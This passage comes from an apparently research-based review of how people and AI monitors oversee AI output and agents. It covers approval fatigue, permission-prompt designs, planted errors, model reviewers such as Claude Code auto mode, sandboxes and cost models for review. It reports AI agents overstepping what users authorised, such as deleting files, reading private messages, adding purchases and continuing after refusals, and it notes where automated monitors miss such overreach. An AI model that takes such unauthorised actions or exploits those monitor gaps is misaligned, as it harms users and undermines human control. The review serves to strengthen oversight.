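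A fall of more than a fifth would matter to patients, but the study was observational, and something other than a loss of skill may have lowered the detection rate. If the patients examined without AI in the later period were healthier, doctors would have found fewer adenomas even if they were as skilled as before. Changes in workload or staffing could have had the same effect. Without a group of doctors who never used AI, these explanations are hard to rule out.

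In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
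| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish decline corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.72. The Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of that size, although the two studies counted different growths.

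Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations when they did the unaided ones, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied much on the AI, since it did not raise their detection rate.

The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Its phases always came in the same order, so the experience that inexperienced doctors gained along the way could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of these doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Early use of AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI went on to do better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

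These studies make skill loss a reasonable concern but do not establish how common it is or how long it lasts. They also measured how well doctors find polyps without AI, which is related to how well they notice an AI's mistakes but is not the same skill.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current AI agents make all of these problems worse. A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's plan, its choice of tools and the consequences of each action. The agent produces this material faster than anyone can read it, and frequent permission prompts add to the fatigue. The person also does less of the underlying work, so they get less practice in the skills they need to judge it.

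They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on them. Tired reviewers approve work that is fluent and easy to skim. Training could then favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review even harder.

They ask developers and the organisations that use agents for different things:

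- **From developers:** interfaces that have people record their own view first, group related actions for review, run automatic checks where no judgement is needed, and require explicit verification before consequential steps.
- **From organisations:** breaks, rotation, regular work without AI, and training in evaluating AI output and noticing one's own fatigue. Reviewers should have the necessary expertise, should not benefit from approving the work, and should not have output targets that discourage scrutiny.
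- **From both:** monitoring of the review itself, for example by planting known errors or by checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers may also change their behavior to score better on the measure, for instance by leaving a page open longer.

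They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents the way they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Another objection is that better explanations and logs would be enough. They agree these would help, but point out that no interface can fix exhaustion or a reviewer's lack of expertise.

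Their argument that agents create bad conditions for review is stronger than their claim that overseeing agents damages people's abilities. They support the second claim with research on other uses of AI and automation, an early study of brain activity during essay writing, and developers' own accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. A direct test would measure how well reviewers find errors before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with people who did the work themselves. The feedback loop is also a prediction rather than an observed effect.

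The paper proposes its measures without testing them, and most of the evidence for the main ones comes from elsewhere:

| Measure | Evidence with AI systems | Older or non-AI evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | None on reviewers of AI output | Laboratory searches; routine use at airports |
| Feedback on missed errors | Programmers improved after seeing results, with no comparison group | Visual search experiments |
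| Training on AI failures | A 20-hour AI course did not prevent mistakes; no untrained comparison group | Remedial training for airport screeners |
| Regular unaided work | Indirect, from colonoscopy | Bainbridge's argument about process operators |
| Rotation | None | Research on automation in the 1990s |
| Second human reviewer | None on reviewers of AI output | Mixed results in visual search |

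### Planted errors and feedback

Airports already plant errors in baggage screening through Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags and afterwards notifies screeners that the threat was fictional. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the system makes targets more frequent, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance.

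In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes, and each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with planted targets to 150 ordinary ones raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68% to 76%, without significantly more false alarms. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the most frequently planted target, but did not inspect more items overall.

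The benefit was therefore narrow. In another experiment, when every planted target was of one kind, students got better at finding that kind but not the other. Similarly, a law firm that planted only invented cases might make reviewers better at spotting them but not at noticing when a real case fails to support the argument. Planted errors need to cover the kinds of mistake the AI makes, including silent defects.

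Planted errors also take time to review. If 1% of outputs are faulty, an organisation would have to add ten planted errors to every 100 outputs to raise the rate to 10%. In the example with two bell curves, a reviewer who adjusted fully to the new rate would catch about three more of the ten real errors in 1,000 outputs, but would also raise about 11 more false alarms and have 100 extra items to review. This is worthwhile if real errors are very harmful. The organisation must also remove every planted error before anyone uses the work.

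Caruso and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, and that telling them after every item whether they were right strengthened this effect. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, which reinforces the expectation that nothing will be. In other experiments they describe, feedback that exaggerated people's misses had the opposite effect. A version without the exaggeration would tell reviewers about the errors they missed instead of confirming each correct approval. Maier and colleagues' feedback reduced how often people handed their work to AI, but it was about how they used AI, not about what they had missed.

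### Training, unaided work and rotation

Failure training shows people examples of an AI's mistakes so that they learn what to look for. Practice on realistic mistakes may help more than a course like the one physicians took in Qazi and colleagues' trial, though the trial did not compare the two.

If skill loss is temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest, regular unaided work might prevent or reverse it. But where AI helps, working without it gives worse results. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI and in 31.9% before they had it, so some patients would be worse off if doctors practised on them unaided. Where possible, reviewers could practise on old cases whose outcomes are known, which would also provide feedback.

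Rotation moves people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same task. Mitchell and colleagues support rotation with research including a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy on how shifting tasks between people and automation affects monitoring. How often to rotate reviewers of AI output is an open question. De Jong adds that employers who measure speed have little reason to keep any practice that slows people down, especially if competitors offer the same AI support without it.

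### A second human reviewer

Adding a second reviewer may catch fewer extra errors than expected, because each reviewer may check less carefully when there is another. The first may count on the second to catch anything serious, and the second may take the first's approval as evidence that the work is sound. If each reviewer independently catches 70% of errors, one misses 30% and two together miss only 9%. But if having a second reviewer lowers each one's rate to 50%, the two together miss 25%, which is not much better than one careful reviewer. If the rate falls below about 45%, they miss more errors than one careful reviewer would.

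Even reviewers who work just as hard may miss the same errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for two AI models gives a joint miss rate of 19.5%, compared with 9% if their misses were independent. At Sullivan & Cromwell, a separate review of citations did not catch the errors either.

The results on double-checking are mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve searches for rare targets, a problem that airport baggage screeners face. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, having two people search together did not help. The only method that worked was showing bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also caused more false alarms. Becker and colleagues cite another study in which a second searcher did reduce the tendency to miss rare targets, but they warn that the cost may be prohibitive.

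*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted catch trials did not improve sensitivity, the share of cancers found, over double screening. This is a reason not to replace a second reader with catch trials in the expectation of finding more cancers, but it does not show how much the second reader adds.

A second review is most likely to be worthwhile if the two reviewers work separately. The second reviewer should record a verdict before seeing the first's, and the organisation can plant errors to measure how many each reviewer catches. Giving them different tasks may also help. For a legal brief, one could confirm that each case exists and is still good law while the other checks whether it supports the argument, so that neither can assume the other has done their part.

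## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out actions itself, so approving an action is often the last chance to stop a mistake, whereas someone who accepts bad advice from an AI system may still notice the mistake before acting on it. A reviewer of a legal brief can read the finished text, but someone approving an action has to predict its effect from a short description. They also have to judge whether the action is safe and whether it is part of what they asked for. For example, buying travel insurance is harmless, but a user who only asked for a flight may not want it.

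### From proposed action to effect

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe how agents work on a person's own computer:

1. The user gives the agent a task.
2. The AI model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command.
3. The software around the model checks the action against its rules, which may allow it, block it or require approval.
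4. If the rules require approval, the user sees a permission prompt, a request to approve the action before the agent takes it.
5. If the user agrees, the software carries out the action, usually with the user's own access to files.
6. The model receives the result and proposes its next action.

This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that an instruction to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100.

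Approval prompts usually show the command but not what it will change. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a dense one-line script and included an option to turn off future prompts for that editing command. A programmer could work out what the script did, but some commands reveal almost nothing about their effects. For example, a routine-looking command to build a program may also run malicious code from a package the program depends on, and the user can't see this from the prompt.

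### Five approval designs

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) covers 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen prompted users for approval during the work, 16 let users restrict where the agent could act, and 14 let them write rules. Many combined several of these designs.

| Design | What the user sees | How often they are asked | How it fails |
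|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A command or description | Up to dozens of times per task | People stop reading, or cannot tell what the action will change |
| Approval of a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Once or a few times per task | The agent departs from the plan, or the plan leaves out a harmful detail |
| Standing rules (allow, ask, never) | A choice for each kind of action | Once per rule, then for every action under "ask" | Broad rules allow too much or block useful work, and "ask" postpones the decision |
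| Review by another model | Usually nothing | Rarely, mainly after repeated blocks | The model misjudges what the user agreed to |
| Restricted workspace with undo | Requests to go outside it, and a list of changes | At the boundary and at the end | Some effects are irreversible, and people may accept the final changes unread |

### Approving each action

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic interprets these rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less as they receive more of them. But most actions are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI reports that an AI reviewer, which cannot get tired, approved 99.1% of the Codex actions referred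 to it.

A better test is whether people reject dangerous actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed |
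|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Blocking every command that either the tester or the AI rejected would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers therefore offered only a 0.6 percentage point "opportunity", as the term is used for combining judgements.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, although testers who had seen more prompts may also have been those who clicked through them fastest. The low starting rate matters more, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before fatigue could set in. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it was about to replace most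 prompts with AI review.

Practitioners describe themselves as more attentive. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, which let people choose more than one answer, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

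How carefully the volunteers checked a request depended on what it was for and whether they expected it. About 77% took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to let an agent read than take other actions, but 62% said they would never give one access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. These priorities are sensible, but the study relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, so it cannot show whether they would notice a dangerous command among dozens of routine ones.

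Refusing a request may also leave the user unsure what the agent will do next. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but continued the task. He could not tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may also need to rule out anything that requires the password, because the agent could otherwise get it elsewhere.

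A series of harmless actions can also add up to something the user would have refused. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes prompts that connect a request with the agent's earlier actions and describe their combined consequence.

### Plans and supervision during the work

People reject plans much more often than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they caught a mistake. But plans involve the kind of decision that users normally make. In Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and only 20% of those on how to do it.

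Rejection rates vary between products. *Waypoint* (2026) describes HULA, a tool that had engineers approve a plan before it wrote any code. They approved 82% of its plans. These rates do not measure how carefully people read. The same paper cites interviews in which developers sometimes assumed that the agent had followed the plan so that they could review less code. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, questions about a plan's assumptions or consequences did not clearly reduce overreliance.

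Another option is to let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.)

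Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by monitoring it instead of approving each step. This is plausible, but interruptions are a weak measure of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, because they can reject an action when the prompt appears. The data therefore show how supervision changes with experience, but not whether experienced users catch more harmful actions.

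Interrupting works only if the person notices the problem before the damage is done. In the same analysis, Anthropic's AI classifier judged 0.8% of agents' actions on the company's developer platform to be irreversible. Agents take so many actions that irreversible ones could be common even at this low rate.

### Standing rules

Rules set in advance could spare people repeated decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 US adults who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and tasks after the trip. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach, going beyond what the user had requested.

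There were three groups:

- **Approval of each action:** participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Review by a model:** an AI model had decided beforehand to allow eight actions and refer ten to the participant, including all seven that were overreach.
- **Standing rules:** participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

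| | Approval of each action | Review by a model | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent on prompts and rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than review by a model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants in all three groups allowed most of the necessary actions. Rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time once the time spent setting them was included.

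The protection was weak mainly because participants mostly chose not to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. "Never" rules blocked 31 actions and "allow" rules let 15 through.

When they saw a prompt, people with standing rules were more likely to approve every one of the seven overreach actions:

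| Share of prompts approved | Approval of each action | Review by a model | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
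| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

If people with standing rules had approved each of these actions as rarely as people who reviewed every action, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, similar to the other group. They therefore blocked less overreach because of their decisions at the prompts, not because of the rules themselves.

Some difference in approval rates is expected, because people who objected strongly to an action may have chosen "never" and so not seen the prompt. That would shift refusals from prompts to rules but leave the total about the same. The total fell by 20 points, so something else must have made people more permissive. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but this is speculation because Yan did not ask participants for their reasons. Participants in all three groups reported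 similarly high levels of control, so feeling in control did not indicate how well they were protected.

The experiment compares three complete designs, so it cannot isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Assignment was also not fully random, because Yan later added participants to the standing-rules group only. Among the 94 participants from the original random assignment, the gaps were larger, at 25 and 19 points, but only 16 of them had standing rules.

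The reviewing model in this study also had less authority than those in current products. It could allow an action or refer it to the participant, but could not block it. The comparison therefore shows how people respond when a model filters out routine requests, but provides little evidence about models that block actions themselves. Filtering did not visibly improve attention, since participants who saw only the referred requests blocked slightly less overreach than those who saw all 18 prompts.

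The participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation, which is too short to test approval fatigue, and had no money or data of their own at stake. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, because a user may welcome an action they did not request. Almost everyone allowed the call to the airport. Without it, approval rates were still 32%, 40% and 61%, so this one action does not explain the difference.

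Programmers seem to write much more permissive rules than Yan's participants did. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. Programmers may write their rules to stop repeated interruptions from prompts, whereas Yan's participants set theirs before seeing any prompts.

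Narrower rules might help with both problems. Yan suggests that after a user has repeatedly approved messages to one person, the system could offer a rule for that person only. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit or time pressure, so the user would need to confirm such a rule deliberately. The software also has to recognise which rule applies. When Yan separately tested an AI classifier that sorted agents' tools into categories, "never" rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed.

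### Review by another model

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to Codex, describes how a separate reviewer agent handles requests to act outside Codex's restricted workspace. The reviewer approves or denies each request and gives a reason. After a denial, Codex must find a safer approach or ask the user. OpenAI reports that sessions with this reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

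Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a similar reviewer, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the decision. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check re-examines whatever the first one flags. In Anthropic's tests, the first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the second reduced this to 0.4% but increased the share of dangerous actions that got through.

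Together, the two checks missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

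Wang and colleagues argue that such errors make human participation necessary, because a short request leaves out much of what the user wants and no model can recover the missing information. They found no product that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

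The evidence partly supports both positions. Anthropic's testers faced commands that were clearly dangerous, so recognising them required attention more than knowledge of what the user wanted. A model has an advantage there because its attention does not fade. The user should have the advantage in judging whether an action goes beyond the task. But when Yan's participants judged every action, they still approved 40% of those that went beyond the task, even though they knew what the task was.

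Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with testers because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

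Users may not know when a model has made a decision for them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most either prompted users frequently or reviewed actions automatically with little transparency. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, they set an email tool to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. In Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw an older session's access to a folder.

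### Undoing changes afterwards

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents damaging, losing or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could let them do so. The reports, dated between February 2024 and March 2026, covered 13 products. The researchers assigned each report one or more causes:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model, for example by misunderstanding the task | 168 |
| The software around it, for example through weak safeguards | 218 |
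| User review | 105 |
| – user had approved actions automatically | 80 |
| – prompt did not show what the action would do | 31 |

Most of the failures in user review therefore happened when nobody was reviewing individual actions, so clearer prompts alone would not have prevented them. But people who get many uninformative prompts have good reason to turn them off. The reports cannot show how often agents cause damage, since people rarely post about sessions that go well and may never notice some kinds of harm.

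A restricted workspace, or sandbox, avoids many approval prompts by letting the agent act freely within set limits. In OpenAI's internal use of Codex, 99.93% of all actions went ahead. Combined with the 99.1% approval rate for actions referred for review, this implies that about 8% of all actions needed a review. But a sandbox can block legitimate work, leading to requests to run commands outside it, and it does not protect the files inside it. Zhong and colleagues identified such problems in 41 reports.

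Their alternative, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect what each command changed and undo it. The system asks the user's permission before the agent reads sensitive files, because no one can undo a password leak. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed or deleted and decides whether to keep the changes.

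Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, so the agents left them for the user to judge. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS (99%) and needed fewer decisions from the user.

With this design, users approving changes to files have to guess much less, because they can see each change instead of predicting what a command will do. The design cannot recall an email or reverse a payment. The final review also has the same weaknesses as other checkpoints. In the three tasks where the agents missed the damage, users could reject it only if they noticed it in the list of changes.

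## Deciding how much to review

Reviewing a permission prompt or a list of changes takes time and attention that the reviewer could spend on something else, so an organisation has to decide which checks are worth making. For a single AI output, let

- *p* be the chance that it contains an error,
- *c* the chance that the reviewer catches the error (one minus the overreliance rate),
- *L* the loss avoided by catching it,
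- *k* the cost of the check,
- *u* the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct output (the underreliance rate), and
- *W* the cost of doing so.

The check pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *u* × *W*.

Suppose a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute. An AI system drafts a routine email, which takes two minutes to check, and a $20,000 payment instruction, which takes ten. The reviewer rejects 5% of sound emails, which costs $1 each time, and 2% of sound payments, which costs $50 each time.

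| | Email | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that the reviewer catches it | 60% | 80% |
| Loss avoided by catching it | $10 | $20,000 |
| Expected gain from the check | $0.30 | $160 |
| Cost of the check | $2 | $10 |
| Expected cost of overturning good work | $0.05 | $1 |
| Net value of the check | −$1.75 | $149 |

The payment is worth checking even though it is less likely to be wrong than the email. It would still be worth checking if only one payment in 1,400 contained an error. Checking the email would be worthwhile only if an error in it cost more than about $68, which could happen if the same text went to hundreds of customers. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials, makes a similar case for having a tutor check the materials once before release instead of leaving each student to check them.

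A stronger check is worth adding if its extra cost is less than the loss from an error multiplied by the chance of an error and by the increase in the share of errors caught. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives essentially the same rule for AI agents working in sequence. If the loss from an error in the payment times the chance of that error is $200, and phoning the supplier would raise the chance of catching it from 80% to 90%, the call would be worth up to $20.

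Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, add that a caught error still has to be fixed, so they subtract the effort of redoing the work and allow for the chance that the person also gets it wrong. They assume that each extra bit of checking finds fewer errors than the one before, since obvious errors are found first.

In their model, the worker who decides how much to check may have less to lose from an error than the employer does. Suppose that *s* minutes spent on the payment catch an error with probability 1 − e^(−*s*/5), and ignore the cost of overturning good work. The employer would want about 18 minutes of checking, which catches 97.5% of errors. An employee who bears the full cost of the time but only a tenth of the loss would stop after seven minutes, when the catch rate is 75%. Skimping on checks can therefore be a rational response to incentives,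 in which case reminders to be careful would do little.

### Limited attention

The rule for one output takes the catch rate as given, but the catch rate may depend on how many other outputs the reviewer has to check. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from the constraint that the number of items times the review time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. When the required time exceeds the available time, some items go unreviewed or all of them get less time. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions cut the hours examiners had for each application. The examiners then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

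Hiring reviewers may provide only temporary relief. If the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years.

To see how limited attention changes the best amount of review, suppose that 5% of 1,000 outputs contain errors and that a reviewer who checks *n* of them catches each error with probability 0.9e^(−*n*/200). This curve is illustrative, not estimated from data.

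| Outputs reviewed | Errors among them | Catch rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 70% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 55% | 2.7 |
| 200 | 10 | 33% | 3.3 |
| 400 | 20 | 12% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.6% | 0.3 |

Reviewing 200 outputs catches about 11 times as many errors as reviewing all 1,000. An extra review increases the total caught only if it raises the number of outputs reviewed by a larger percentage than it lowers the catch rate. With this curve, the two percentages are equal at 200 reviews, so the total peaks there. If scrutiny fell a tenth as fast, with 2,000 in place of 200 in the formula, reviewing all 1,000 would catch the most errors, about 27.

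The result also depends on whether attention is lower for every item or declines as the person works. The formula applies the same catch rate to every item, as if a person facing 1,000 outputs skimmed from the start. If attention instead declined with each item, so that the *n*th output had a catch rate of 0.9e^(−*n*/200), the first 200 reviews would catch 5.7 errors and all 1,000 would catch 8.9. The later reviews would catch few errors, but they would not reduce the number caught earlier. Reviewing more items lowers the total caught only when it takes attention away from items the person would have reviewed anyway.

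*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this decision for the actions of AI coding agents. A guard program scores the risk of each action, allows the low-scoring ones and escalates the rest to a person. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan applied the model to 125 actions, labelled by hand and deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Eighty-three of them were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking.

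| Reviews before reliability falls | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything did worse because harmless actions used up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrived. Turan tested no human reviewers and says that the result follows from the assumed decline. The percentages also depend on an unusual set of actions, two-thirds of them dangerous, so they don't show how much a real system should escalate.

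### Does scrutiny really fall?

The best field evidence of a decline in scrutiny comes from programmers reviewing pull requests, or proposed code changes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell.

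Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers also commented less. But the agents received updates during the study that may have improved their code, and better code needs fewer comments. The study did not measure code quality, so it cannot show whether reviewers missed more errors. It also tracked experience over months rather than the number of reviews in a day.

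A study of breast screening without AI provides a counterexample. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the mammograms of more than a million women, read by 360 experts. The share of cancers found did not fall over as many as 200 cases read without a break of at least 20 minutes. Readers sped up from 74 to 55 seconds a case and recalled fewer women for further tests (3.2% instead of 4.7%), which meant fewer false alarms.

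These experts set their own pace and chose when to rest, which people answering an agent's prompts often cannot do. A decline in scrutiny is therefore not inevitable, and an organisation should measure its reviewers' catch rate at different workloads before setting a limit. If the rate holds steady as workload rises, cost is the only reason to review less.

### Choosing what to review

An organisation that cannot review everything well has to select. Return to the 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, and suppose that an error costs $1,000 in 200 high-stakes outputs and $10 in the others. The AI reports low confidence in 200 outputs, which contain 30 of the errors, and its confidence is unrelated to the stakes. With the assumed attention curve, the options compare as follows:

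| What the reviewer checks | Reviews | Errors caught | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 0.3 | $60 |
| A random sample | 200 | 3.3 | $690 |
| Low-confidence outputs | 200 | 9.9 | $2,070 |
| High-stakes outputs | 200 | 3.3 | $3,310 |
| Outputs that are both high-stakes and low-confidence | 40 | 4.4 | $4,420 |
| The same 40, plus 20 chosen at random from the rest | 60 | 4.6 | $4,060 |

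Selecting outputs to review by confidence catches the most errors, but selecting them by stakes prevents more harm. Combining the two works best because a reviewer can give 40 outputs much more attention than 200. If steady attention kept the catch rate at 90%, reviewing all 1,000 outputs would avoid the most loss, about $9,360, but that might not justify the extra work.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) estimates how much using AI models' confidence to decide what to review can reduce human checking. Models from four families did six kinds of document work typical of regulated financial firms, such as extracting terms from fund documents and reconciling accounts. Ahuja used half of the cases to set a confidence threshold for review, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1% of items, and tested it on the other half. When the models cited sources and stated their confidence, reviewers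 would have had to inspect 49% of the output, and the error limit held in 17 of 20 set-ups.

Without stated confidence, the review load was 100%, because Ahuja assumed that a reviewer would then have no basis for choosing what to check. But a reviewer could also choose using past accuracy on each kind of task. Every model extracted the fund terms without error, so an organisation that had measured this could check a small sample of that work. Ahuja also calculated the review load without observing any reviewers, so the results leave out errors that reviewers would overlook.

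Two systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Selecting outputs for review by confidence misses the errors that the model makes confidently, however low the threshold. In the example, it misses 20 of the 50 errors, including four of the ten expensive ones. On one of Ahuja's tasks, summarising real fund documents, confidence was almost useless for identifying errors, with an area under the curve of 0.52. The reviewed outputs are also unrepresentative of the rest. In the example, 15% of low-confidence outputs contain errors, compared with 2.5% of confident ones and 5% overall.

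A random sample corrects this because every output has the same chance of selection, whatever the model's confidence. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, an organisation needs

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456 outputs.

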